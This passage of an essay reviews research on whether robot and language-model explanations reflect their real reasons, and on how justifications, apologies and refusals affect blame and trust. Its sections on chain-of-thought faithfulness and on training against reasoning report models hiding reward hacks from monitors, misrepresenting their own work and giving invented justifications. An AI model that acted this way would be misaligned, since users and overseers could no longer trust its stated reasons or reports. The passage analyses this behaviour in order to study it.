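Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A model's calculation involves a huge number of small influences, and any account of it in words must omit most of them. Perhaps the head nurse's opinion made the care robot give more weight to the danger of a missed dose, and that danger then determined its decision. Reasoning that mentioned only the danger would be accurate but incomplete.

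They first reproduced the usual poor result. In three small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the reasoning that had failed. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and checked whether the answer changed, which would mean that the reasoning had affected it. More than 20% of the failures passed this test in many settings, and as many as 60% in one. In another, they trained the model to forget a single step of its reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. For one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the cases they could test passed.

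They also sampled many explanations for the same question. If n samples follow the hint and c of those mention it, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen samples mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With a professor's hint, this chance came close to 0.9 for Google's gemma-3-4b at k = 16, though it stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. It hardly rose at all for hints in data tags or visual markers. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the model had left the hint out for brevity, since more samples would not help if the omission were systematic.

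However, the formula overstates how likely the model is to mention the head nurse to the resident, who asks once and gets one answer. If only 4 of 32 samples mention her, a single answer has a 12.5% chance of doing so, but a batch of 16 of those samples has a 95% chance of containing at least one that does.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint does not prove that the stated reasons are fake, and they don't claim that all written reasoning is faithful. But an incomplete explanation can still be a bad one for the resident. If the head nurse's opinion tipped the decision, an explanation that omits her doesn't tell the resident whom to complain to.

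### From exam questions to a bedroom door

None of these experiments involved a robot. Their results apply most directly to robots in which a language model, such as the orchestrator in Google's robot systems, writes out its reasoning before choosing an action. The results apply less to movement. If a separate action model makes the robot open the door abruptly, the orchestrator may have no information about why, and any explanation it gives would be a guess.

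Exam questions are also easier to test than a robot's decisions in a care home. The researcher plants the hint and can compare the answers with and without it. On a real night round, the robot takes in the schedule, the time, the closed door, the silence after its knock and whatever the staff said that afternoon, and two of these might each have been enough to make it enter. Changing only one of them would then make no difference, so the test would miss both.

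The planner of Kasenberg and colleagues avoids much of this difficulty because its answers come from the same rules and costs as its decisions. Young describes a similar idea for language models, in which the model translates a question into computer code and the code produces the answer, so the stated steps are the ones actually used. But the method works only for problems that someone can put into code, and it is not obvious how to do that for a situation involving a frightened resident.

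Evidence is mixed on whether reading a robot's written reasoning, faithful or not, helps someone supervise it. The UK's AI Security Institute had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra check records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in a security simulation. According to Exame, the checker missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor a cause, but a plausible reason may have led the checker to dismiss actions it would otherwise have flagged. A night manager who reads "entered to prevent harm" beside a door log could make the same mistake. In other tests, however, reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions did not.

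### Training a robot to sound justified

Developers want robots to give reasons that people accept, and they can train for this by rewarding the model when its reasons are acceptable. This training can weaken the connection between the reason a robot gives and what caused it to act.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. The report measures the effect on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. During training, words about hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

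In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate, so pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline in the other run. But that decline occurred in one small run, separate from any model Google released, and the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end.

Suppose a company pays people to rate the care robot's justifications. They give low marks to "I came in because waiting in the corridor drains my battery" and high marks to "I came in because your safety comes first." The robot can earn better marks by no longer entering rooms for the sake of its battery, or by still doing so and talking about safety. Raters who judge only the sentence can't tell which it has done. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how reasoning that derives an answer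 can earn the same reward as reasoning that only appears to, and how training drifts towards the fabricated kind once it is easier to produce or more reliable.

A company might try to avoid this by rating only what the robot says aloud and leaving its private reasoning alone. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* suggests this may not be enough. In its experiments, penalising certain words in the final output of a small model, Qwen3-4B, could also discourage those words in its reasoning. Harmless-looking reasoning tends to precede harmless-looking output, so a reward for the output reinforces both. Other experiments have found no such effect, and *predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought* calls the overall evidence inconsistent.

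Speech is also the part that a model can adjust most easily. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* covers a study that gave more than 13 models instructions such as avoiding the word "chromosome". Depending on the model, they followed such instructions 0.1% to 36.1% of the time in their reasoning, but 37.8% to 69.3% of the time in their final output. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over its reasoning, so the low figures don't hold for every developer's models.

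In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes Google's stated policy, which is to avoid training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. A robot maker could adopt a similar rule for the moral reasons its robot gives. It could reward the robot for speaking clearly and politely, and check the content of each reason against what changes the robot's behaviour in simulation.

Another option is to reward disclosure. Siegel and Turpin, in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe a method that trains models to disclose when a cue in the question has influenced them. Ordinary models did not mention the cue in the vast majority of cases, while models trained this way almost always did. To use this method, a robot maker would need to know which influences to train for. Zaman and Srivastava also worry that such training could teach models to mention hints without making the rest of the explanation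 more accurate.

A robot may also justify its real reason while disclosing it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a study in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes came with an explicit written rationale, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A care robot trained to disclose might say that it came in to save its battery and add that a charged robot is safer for everyone. The resident would at least know the robot's real reason and could dispute it.

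### People invent reasons too

A defender of the robot can reply that people, too, give reasons that aren't the real ones. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

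In an experiment on choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. Some explained their choice by details, such as earrings, that appeared only on the face they had rejected. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed some of participants' answers to a survey of moral opinions. They found that 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just said.

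After-the-fact rationalisation, in which a speaker constructs a reason after deciding and presents it as the cause, is ordinary human behaviour. This is a fair answer to someone who calls the robot a liar, because the shoppers weren't lying and a model's false account may not involve a plan to deceive either. *why do models task game* reports that when models misrepresent their own work, the reasoning beforehand often contains nothing more suspicious than "Let me summarize what I've done." It is unclear whether this reflects an intention to deceive or a habit that happens to produce falsehoods.

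The reply is much less useful to the resident. She wants to know why the robot came in, and an invented reason is poor evidence of that, no matter who gives it. If nurses rationalise too, she has reason to doubt them as well.

People's limited insight into their own reasons doesn't excuse a manufacturer whose robot misstates its reasons. Before a robot enters a home, its developer can rerun a decision a thousand times with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a nurse's decision. The developer can also fit the robot with an event recorder that stores what the robot sensed and chose. The company chooses how closely the robot's speech depends on its decisions. Sometimes it will have good reasons to choose a loose connection, because a language model can discuss things that a list of rules can't.

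A person who gives a reason also makes a commitment. If a nurse says she went in because of the heart medicine, and the next day she goes in with a vitamin pill, her colleagues can remind her of what she said, and she may well change her behaviour. A reason she made up on the spot can therefore become one she acts on. A robot's reason has this effect only if the system stores it and uses it in later decisions, and many chat systems would just produce another good reason the next day.

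The human experiments also rely on quick choices about stockings and faces, or on survey answers that people may have given little thought. Someone who has spent several minutes weighing a decision may report their reasons more accurately. The language models that Samway and colleagues tested likewise gave reasons that matched their choices more closely when they reasoned first. A developer who takes the comparison with people seriously would therefore have the robot work out its reasons before it acts.

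### Deception about the world, the robot and its abilities

A robot can also mislead people by design. The philosopher John Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robot deception. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) described these and tested them on the public in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*.

In external state deception, the robot misrepresents something in the world outside itself, as the care robot would if it told the resident that the nurse had approved the visit when she had not. In superficial state deception, the robot signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks, for example by saying it was worried or by displaying distress. In hidden state deception, the robot conceals a capacity or inner state that it has, for example by telling the resident that it only delivers medicine while its camera records the bedroom.

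An invented justification can belong to two of these at once. If the robot came in to save its battery but says it was thinking of her heart, it hides its real goal and claims a concern it did not have. But Rosero and colleagues define deception as intentional or a matter of design, so a language model that produces a false reason nobody intended misleads the resident without clearly deceiving her. This defence is weaker if the manufacturer has seen the test results and still sells the robot unchanged.

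Philosophers and roboticists disagree most about superficial states. Some argue that a robot's show of emotion leaves people open to manipulation or gradually damages their ability to read one another. Others, including Danaher, think such a show need not deceive anyone if the robot behaves consistently and its design gives people a realistic idea of what it can do. Danaher considers hidden states more serious because a person who discovers one may feel betrayed.

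Rosero and colleagues asked 498 people recruited online to read one of three short stories and rate the robot in it.

| What the robot did | Kind of deception | Approval (−100 to +100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Answered "yes, deceptive" | Wrote that it was not justifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told a woman with Alzheimer's that her dead husband would be home soon | External state | 22.7 | 62.4 | 93 of 169 | 10 |
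| Secretly filmed a guest while cleaning a rented house | Hidden state | −74.6 | 78.3 | 117 of 161 | 58 |
| Complained to a fellow shop worker that it would be sore after lifting a couch | Superficial state | −39.3 | 60.4 | 92 of 166 | 38 |

People found the lie about the husband roughly as deceptive as the complaint about soreness, yet on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the complaint. They evidently considered the purpose of the deception. Approval of the lie varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59.4 points.

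The researchers then asked, "How would you justify what the robot did?" For the lie, 64 participants said it prevented harm and 34 said it spared the woman's feelings. For the filming, 23 mentioned burglaries or safety and 15 thought the owner might be checking the quality of the cleaning. For the complaint, 44 said the robot was trying to bond with its colleague, and one mentioned research. For each story, some people wrote instead that the robot was following its program or could not deceive.

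The story gives no reason for the filming, but it mentions a string of robberies in the area, and participants used these to defend it. If a robot said "I was recording for your protection", some listeners would already have thought of that explanation and might accept it without asking whether it was true.

Because each kind of deception appeared in only one story, we can't tell from the ratings whether participants were responding to the kind of deception or to the circumstances. The lie protects a vulnerable woman from grief, while the filming invades a stranger's privacy for no stated purpose. If the robot had lied to sell the woman something, or had hidden a fall detector that later saved the guest's life, the order of the ratings might well have reversed. The robot also hadn't deceived any of the participants themselves.

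Their answers about who else had behaved deceptively varied just as much. In the stories about the lie and the complaint, roughly three-quarters of participants named only the robot. In the filming story, 32 of 161 did so, while 111 named the owner or manager of the house and 16 named the robot's programmer or creator.

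## What explanations, justifications and apologies do to blame and trust

A robot's account of its own conduct can change what people think of the robot, whether or not the account is faithful. Experiments usually measure blame, trust or both. The resident's blame is for one past act, the visit to her bedroom, while her trust is about what she expects from the robot on other nights, when she is asleep and can't check. Researchers often split trust into beliefs about ability (the robot can do its job), integrity (it is honest) and benevolence (it cares about the person relying on it). A single sentence from the robot can strengthen one of these beliefs while weakening another.

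### Blaming the act and trusting the robot

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* (Phillips and Malle, 2025) provides the best evidence that justifications help. It reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants in total, on robots that had to break one norm to keep another. Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than explanations alone did, even when participants directly disagreed with what the robot had done. The later experiments replicated and generalised the result.

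The finding about disagreement is unexpected because Malle argues that a justification lowers blame only if the community accepts it, and someone who thinks the robot should have done the opposite has presumably not accepted it. Phillips and Malle conclude that people blame the robot for the particular violation while also appreciating its general competence to make trustworthy decisions.

The care robot's visit shows how a justification can increase trust without removing blame. Suppose the resident thinks her privacy matters more than a punctual dose. Until the robot speaks, it may, for all she knows, have mistaken her room for the storeroom, have a broken door sensor, or have no rule about bedrooms. If she believes the robot when it says that a missed dose could harm her heart and that her safety comes before asking permission, she can rule out all three. She still thinks it was wrong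 to come in, but she now has reason to think that the robot takes her rule into account and breaks it only for something serious. She can therefore expect it to stay outside when it is only delivering clean towels. "My schedule lists a delivery to this room at nine" would not give her that reassurance, because towels could be on the schedule too.

This finding shows that a justification restores some of the trust lost through the violation. It doesn't show that the resident will trust the robot more after the visit than she did before it, or that a robot gains by breaking rules and then defending itself well. Perceived trustworthiness is also only an opinion, and she might rate the robot highly but still block her door against it.

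An explanation can repair some kinds of trust but not others. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), participants encountered a hazard while working with a human or robotic partner. The partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk because it put the mission first. Admitting the error repaired trust in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining the choice repaired trust only in its ability. The results were the same for human and robotic partners.

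A partner that puts the mission first has named a value, so its explanation comes close to a justification. Its poor result is still weak evidence against Phillips and Malle, because they compared a justification with a bare explanation, whereas this experiment compared a deliberate risk with a mistake. The value was also speed, at the expense of safety. A teammate who hears that the partner took the risk on purpose learns that it can spot danger and might well accept the same danger again, so it is sensible to trust its ability but doubt its benevolence. The care robot appeals to the resident's own health, which is a much easier value for her to accept.

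People also notice when a reason is missing. Participants put moral questions to Delphi, an AI model trained to answer them, through either a humanlike robot or a web page. They rated its moral competence highly and considered it trustworthy, but it fell short because it did not justify its verdicts, and they hesitated to rely on such a system in future. Delphi was answering questions rather than defending its own conduct, so this is only indirect evidence about what a resident would want to hear.

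### A principle stated in advance

Banks and Koban (2021), in *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors*, found almost no effect when a robot stated its guiding principle before describing what it had done. To find principles that ordinary people would recognise, they first ran a study in which 348 people watched videos of either a robot or a woman, both called Ray, responding to moral dilemmas such as whether to cheat in a job exam. After each video, participants wrote why they thought Ray would behave that way, and Banks and Koban sorted the answers into five "ground rules".

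In the second study, 410 people watched a video in which the robot, Ray, stated one of the five rules as its own. Ray then described seven episodes in which it had kept one norm while breaking another. For example, it had harmed someone to protect its friends, and cheated at trivia to draw level with a cheating competitor. Participants rated how good each action was and how responsible Ray was for it on seven-point scales, and later answered questions about trust. The third study, which the pandemic cut short, repeated the procedure with 76 students in front of the actual robot.

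The choice of rule made no significant overall difference to goodness, responsibility or trust in either experiment. The table shows the average goodness ratings for the episode where the choice seemed to matter most.

| Rule the robot stated | Times people gave this kind of reason in the first study | Goodness of harming someone to protect friends (video) | Goodness of the same act (in person) |
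|---|---|---|---|
| I do whatever helps myself | 410 | 4.29 | 4.07 |
| I do whatever is good | 320 | 4.02 | 3.85 |
| I do whatever helps others | 158 | 3.30 | 3.36 |
| I do whatever is logical | 150 | 4.30 | 4.14 |
| I do whatever is normal | 133 | 3.92 | 4.07 |

The rule about helping others has the lowest rating in both columns. People may judge a robot more harshly for hurting somebody if it had promised to help others. The evidence for this is weak, because the effect was significant only in the video study, and even there no two rules differed significantly in a direct comparison. The other exception came from the in-person study, where students who had heard the rule about being normal held Ray less responsible for putting a bully in his own trap (4.00, against 5.07 to 5.71 for the other rules). Banks and Koban ran 28 tests of this kind across the two studies and got two significant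 results. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce 1.4 on average (28 × 0.05), and they acknowledge that chance may be the explanation.

These results don't contradict Phillips and Malle's. Ray stated a general rule before any of the episodes, so participants had to work out what "I do whatever is logical" had to do with cheating at trivia. The episodes also contained their own justifications. Whichever rule came first, everyone heard that Ray had harmed someone to protect friends, so the rule could add little justification. Finally, because every participant heard a rule, Banks and Koban could compare rules but could not measure the effect of stating one at all.

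People may also have forgotten the rule quickly. Straight after the video, 66% of participants could pick out the rule Ray had stated, compared with 51% in the laboratory, where the question came at the end of the session. Participants in the video study who were more afraid of technology were more likely to choose the wrong rule. A care home would probably gain little by having its robot announce on the first day that it always does what is good, because the resident needs a reason about her door, given on the night.

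### A reason for not coming

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tracked trust as an explanation took effect. Thirty-eight people played a firefighting game of about 20 minutes with a robot teammate. They could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot declined to come right away. It told half the players "I'm busy." It told the rest that it couldn't come right then and added, "I need to go help someone evacuate the building first." In both versions the robot was helping a character get out, but the players didn't know this. It returned after 30 seconds.

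At nine points in the game, players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 on a screen. They also filled in a longer trust questionnaire before and after playing.

| Average trust | "I'm busy" | Reason about the evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the refusal (1 to 10) | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |
| Questionnaire, before playing | 70.59 | 72.20 |
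| Questionnaire, after playing | 64.24 | 66.41 |

Trust fell steeply in both groups, so the reason did little to cushion the blow. Its benefit came later. Dividing the recovery by the fall gives the share of lost trust that each group regained:

"I'm busy": (6.21 − 4.26) ÷ (8.11 − 4.26) = 1.95 ÷ 3.85 ≈ 51%

Reason: (7.89 − 4.74) ÷ (7.95 − 4.74) = 3.15 ÷ 3.21 ≈ 98%

The difference between the groups at the end of the game was statistically significant (p = .026). Webb and colleagues suggest that the immediate emotional response to a rejection may be separate from the thinking that follows. If so, a resident may not calm down while a care robot is still talking, and an experiment that measures trust only in the first minute could miss the benefit.

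The questionnaire results are much less impressive. Scores fell by 6.35 points in the "I'm busy" group and by 5.79 points in the other group. The difference of about half a point is no sign that the reason helped, although Webb and colleagues stress that only the first decline was significant (p = .047, against p = .090). Those p-values are also rough, because the test used to compare each group's scores before and after is meant for separate sets of people. Two items do fit the ten-point scale results. Ratings of the robot's integrity and of whether it acted as part of the team rose among players who heard the reason and fell among those who didn't.

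Each group had 19 people, so the result needs repeating. The two messages also differ in more than whether they give a reason. The longer one is more polite than the curt "I'm busy", and the words "right now" and "first" imply that the robot will come when it has finished, which it then did. The reason also implicitly justifies the delay, since nobody needs to be told why getting a person out of a burning building matters more than putting out a fire. The experiment therefore can't show whether players responded to the moral priority or simply to getting some explanation for the delay. A third group could settle this if the robot told them, just as politely, that it had to finish checking the second floor first.

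### Apologies, denials and promises

A robot that has simply failed has no norm to point to. It can apologise, deny the failure or promise to improve, which are the usual forms of trust repair, meaning anything said or done after a failure or wrong to restore trust. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, tested all three on 400 people recruited online. Each participant worked in a virtual warehouse and checked ten boxes that a robot had picked. In four of the five groups the robot picked the wrong box three times, at the third, sixth and ninth attempts. After each error it said one of these things, or nothing:

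- "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time."
- "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong."
- "I'll do better next time and get the right box."

The fifth group worked with a robot that made no errors. Before starting, participants rated how capable they thought the robot was of conscious experience, such as emotion or pain, and of intentional agency, such as planning and self-control. Esterwood and Robert subtracted each person's trust before an error from their trust after the error and the robot's response. The slopes below show how much this difference increased for each extra point on the conscious-experience scale.

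| Robot's response to its errors | Slope | p-value (against no slope at all) |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.15 | .11 |
| Denial | 0.32 | < .001 |
| Apology | 0.44 | < .001 |
| Promise | −0.01 | .91 |

People who thought the robot could feel responded better to its apology, presumably because they found it more sincere. Esterwood and Robert conclude the same about denials, but the evidence is weaker. The slope for apologies was significantly steeper than for silence (p = .025), whereas the slope for denials was not (p = .147). Beliefs about the robot's agency made no difference to any of the responses. The design may have made promises less effective, since the robot broke its promise at the sixth box and again at the ninth.

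Esterwood and Robert measured people's beliefs about the robot's mind but did not try to change them, so some other trait could explain both the beliefs and the forgiveness. They still suggest that designers could make apologies more effective by encouraging people to see robots as capable of experience, for instance through a friendly manner, though they add that this may be deceptive. For the care robot, this approach would mean persuading the resident that the machine has feelings so that she will accept its regret.

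The strategies rank differently in other experiments. Esterwood and Robert's *Do You Still Trust Me?* reports preliminary results from 164 people who worked with either a humanlike or a more mechanical robot. Promises did best on integrity and benevolence, and apologies did better than denials. The study also tested an explanation, quoted in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots who goof* as "I see that was the wrong serial number." This identifies the error but not its cause, so it is a weak test of what a proper explanation could do.

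Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (Wadley, 2023) reports on research in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to restore trust fully after three mistakes. The warehouse experiment is a partial exception, because apologies and denials continued to work on people who believed the robot had a lot of conscious experience. This is slightly worrying, since the robot kept making the same mistake.

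The kind of failure also matters. In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), 82 people took part in a competitive game in which a robot broke a promise and then either apologised or denied it. The researchers presented the breach as a lapse of either competence or integrity. Webb and colleagues summarise the outcome as showing that an apology can help when people attribute the failure to a lack of competence. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf), a laboratory study, found that violations of integrity did more damage to moral trust, while failures of competence affected trust in the robot's performance. After either kind of failure, denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did.

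Compensation deserves more attention than it usually gets. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* compared it with apology, denial, explanation and silence after both moral and performance violations, and compensation worked best. An apology takes the robot no effort. If the care robot has woken the resident, it could rearrange its rounds so that nothing else disturbs her until morning, which would help her even if she thought its regret was meaningless.

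### Reasons that sound wrong from a robot

Some reasons that people would accept from a nurse are hard to believe from a machine. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) studied this in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, using a deliberately odd offer. Participants read that a person or a small humanoid robot approached them on a walk, said it had been eating with friends, and offered them a leftover cookie. In half the stories, it also offered them $2 to eat the cookie. Earlier research had found that overly generous offers make people imagine "phantom costs", hidden risks or bad intentions that would explain the generosity.

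The 292 people in the final sample rated on a seven-point scale how plausible it was that the speaker had been eating cookies with friends. The human averaged 5.45 and the robot 2.75. People who found the story more plausible suspected fewer bad intentions, trusted the speaker more and were more willing to eat the cookie. The link between implausibility and suspicion was stronger for the robot than for the human.

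Lebrun and colleagues did not vary plausibility independently, and participants answered the questions about bad intentions before the one about plausibility. Those who already distrusted the robot may therefore have rated its story less plausible. Nobody in the story had done anything wrong, either. Still, the finding fits the warehouse results, in which an apology worked better on people who could believe that the robot had feelings. A care robot that says "I was worried about you" will sound sincere to some residents, while others will wonder why it is pretending.

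In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, readers stopped holding the robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones once the researchers removed mental terms from the stories and clarified the question about responsibility. Instead, readers gave more praise for good consequences. The researchers suggest that people default to charitable explanations when the text doesn't mention a guilty state of mind. A justification rules out such an explanation because it concedes that the violation was deliberate. A resident who finds the reason unconvincing may therefore blame the robot more than if it had given no reason and she had assumed a malfunction.

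### Whether the robot deserves the lower blame

In both the firefighting game and the warehouse, robots that said different things behaved identically. The firefighting robot came back after 30 seconds whether it had given a reason or not. All four error-prone warehouse robots picked the right box seven times out of ten. Differences in trust between these groups therefore reflect only what the robots said. The firefighting robot's reason was true, but players couldn't see the evacuation, and the game would have been the same if the robot had invented it.

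*A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) distinguishes under-trust, where a person distrusts a reliable system, from over-trust, where a person relies too much on an unreliable one. An apology might correct under-trust if the robot has fixed its fault, but if it hasn't, an apology that works produces over-trust. Esterwood and Robert warn about this second case and point out that the risks are physical as well as psychological. A resident who forgives a robot for bringing the wrong pills because it apologised well may take the next ones without checking them.

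How far a reason should change the resident's mind depends on how often a bad robot would give it too. In terms of odds:

new odds that the robot is careful = old odds × (chance that a careful robot gives this reason ÷ chance that a careless one does)

Suppose she starts out thinking the robot is equally likely to be careful, meaning that it weighs her wishes, or careless, meaning that it walks into any room on its list. If careful robots would mention her heart nine times out of ten and careless ones three times out of ten, hearing the robot mention it should raise her confidence that it is careful from 50% to 75%. If the manufacturer has trained both kinds to mention her heart nine times out of ten, the reason is no evidence, and her confidence should stay at 50%. The trained reason might calm her just as well, and then the robot would not have earned the reduction in blame.

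The best defence of justifications is that they let people judge a robot's priorities. The resident can't tell from the visit alone how the robot ranks her privacy against her medicine. Once it says that her safety comes before asking permission, she can dispute the ranking, ask the nurse to change it, or demand an exception for vitamins. "I am sorry" gives her nothing comparable to argue with. She learns something she needed to know from the justification even if she doesn't blame the robot less, or becomes angrier on learning that someone ranked her privacy second. *Trust violations due to error or choice* provides some evidence that people use such information sensibly, since participants who heard that their partner had knowingly taken a risk did not regain trust in its benevolence.

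The reply only works if the robot acts on the ranking it states. This makes Phillips and Malle's result about disagreement harder to interpret. Participants may have recognised that the robot could handle a difficult decision, even though they would have decided differently. Or they may have been impressed by its talk of norms and values, and would have been equally impressed if it had chosen at random. An experiment could separate these explanations by letting people watch the robot make several more decisions after its justification. The decisions would follow the stated priority in one group but not in the other. If justifications help people judge the robot, trust should persist in the first group and fall sharply in the second.

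Among people, social pressure does some of this checking. Voiklis and Malle argue that the social regulation of behaviour also constrains moral judgments to be fair and based on evidence. A resident who refused to listen to any reason for the visit would be judging unfairly, so she has some obligation to hear the robot's justification. But the justification needs evidence too, and she is entitled to ask for the door log and the schedule before she accepts it. A nurse would lose her colleagues' good opinion if they caught her inventing reasons, which gives her a motive to be truthful that the robot lacks.

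Kureha (2023), in *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*, sets out the objection that robot apologies may harm society by leading people to attribute responsibility wrongly. A robot that tells a resident "I am sorry, I came in without your permission" presents itself as the wrongdoer. If the home's manager chose the weights that made it enter, a resident who forgives the robot has forgiven the wrong party, and the manager has no reason to change the weights.

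The experiments also give manufacturers an incentive to describe choices as errors. More kinds of trust recovered after mistakes than after deliberate risks. In a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen that Webb and colleagues describe, attributing the robot's failure to external factors repaired trust best, and attributing it to a lack of integrity repaired trust least. A company that tuned its care robot for trust scores alone might therefore teach it to tell the resident that the corridor was dark and it had misread the door number, when it had deliberately put her medicine first. She would probably forgive the mistake sooner than the decision, which she would never learn about.

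## Refusing a command and saying why

A robot that refuses a command and says why gives its reason before anything has happened, unlike one that defends or expresses regret for something it has already done. The person can still correct a mistake, supply a missing fact or ask somebody else. A robot explains a refusal well when it says what would have to change for it to agree, or that nothing would make it agree.

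### Five checks before accepting an order

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list five conditions that an order should meet before a robot accepts it. Suppose that a carer on the night shift is in a hurry and tells the care robot to record the resident's dose as taken, although the pill is still on its tray. The five checks would look like this:

| Check | What the robot asks about the carer's order | Reply if the check fails |
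|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Do I know how to make an entry in the medicine record? | "I do not know how to do that." |
| Capacity | Am I able to reach the record? | "I have lost my connection to the record." |
| Priority and timing | Am I free to do it now? | "I am helping another resident to bed first." |
| Social role | Does my role oblige me to do this for a carer? | "Only the nurse can ask me to change the record." |
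| Permissibility | Can I do it without violating a norm? | "I will not record the dose as taken, because the nurse relies on that record." |

If carers may normally ask for entries and the robot is free and connected, the order passes the first four checks and fails the last. The robot gives the failed check as its reason, so the refusal is a faithful explanation. The carer can also use the reason to decide what to do next. If the robot were busy, she could wait, and if she lacked the authority, she could fetch the nurse. Because the order failed the last check, she can get the entry made only by giving the resident her pill.

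Few people would object to a robot that declines because it is busy or doesn't know how. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues defend the checks on role and permissibility with examples of robots that obey too readily. A stranger in the street says "follow me", and the robot follows. A care-home resident asks for help in her room, and the robot leaves the common area where it was on duty. A contractor asks for one more plank, and the robot rips a board off the neighbour's fence. Nothing was wrong with the contractor's request, so a robot has to check its plan for carrying out an order as well as the order itself.

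Briggs and Scheutz built a program that combines role and permissibility in one rule:

obliged to do X, and not permitted to leave X undone ⇒ adopt X as a goal

A supervisor's order creates an obligation unless the designers have reserved that task for an administrator. The program's only moral principle is that anyone may decline to do something that could harm any agent, including the robot itself. If the robot acted only on obligations, it would never do a favour. If a visitor with no authority asked it to pick up her glove, it would have no obligation and therefore no goal.

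In their demonstration, a small humanoid robot stands near the edge of a desk and a person tells it to walk forward. The robot knows how to walk, the speaker has authority, and it has no information that walking is dangerous, so it adopts the goal. Its sonar sensors then detect nothing ahead to stand on. The goal fails and the robot says, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead."

The robot now has a stored belief that the support is missing. When the person repeats the order, the program infers that walking could harm the robot, so the permissibility check fails and the robot replies, "But, it is unsafe." The person says, "I will catch you." The program treats this as an exception to its rule about edges, and the robot walks when it is next ordered to.

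The program therefore runs the checks in a different order from the list, starting with knowledge, then role and permissibility. It detects some physical obstacles only when the robot tries to act. The robot responded to the same missing support first by saying it could not obey, and then by giving safety as the reason. A person who heard only the first statement might not realise that the robot was able to walk off the desk.

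The robot also took the person's word that someone would catch it, which it had no way to check. The care robot might likewise be unable to check a carer who says, "The nurse told me it was fine." The link between a failed check and the spoken reason was partly hand-written, so a careless designer could attach a misleading sentence to the right check. Briggs and Scheutz present the system as a proof of concept and did not test it on users.

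Another weakness is that the program stops at the first failed check. If nobody has taught the care robot to edit the medicine record, the knowledge check fails and the robot tells the carer, "Sorry, I do not know how to do that." The program never checks whether a false entry would be wrong. The carer could reasonably conclude that the robot will falsify records once someone teaches it how.

### Asking which computer to knock over

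Robots can give the same impression by asking an innocent question. If someone asks for "the cup" and there are two, it makes sense to ask which one. Dialogue software for robots has typically asked for clarification as soon as it detects an ambiguity, before any moral check. So a robot that would never damage property may respond to "Please knock over the computer" by asking whether to knock over the left one or the right one.

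People normally assume that a question is relevant to what happens next. If a robot asks whether to knock over the left or the right computer, it implies that it is willing to knock over at least one of them, because otherwise the answer wouldn't matter. A later refusal may not cancel that implication. If a robot asks whether "the student" it should punch is Alice or Bob, and then refuses to punch Alice, it leaves open whether it would punch Bob.

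Jackson and Williams, in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested the effect of such a question in 2019 on 58 people recruited online. Everyone first read that robots should not intentionally damage people's property, then watched a video in which a humanoid robot told a man that an experiment had been running all night on one of two computers. Participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, and how permissible they thought the robot would believe it to be, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible).

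Half of them then saw the man ask the robot to knock over "the computer", and the other half saw him ask it to inspect "the computer". In both videos the robot asked whether he meant the left or the right one. Everyone answered the two questions again.

| Rating | Bayes factor for a difference between the groups | Size of the difference |
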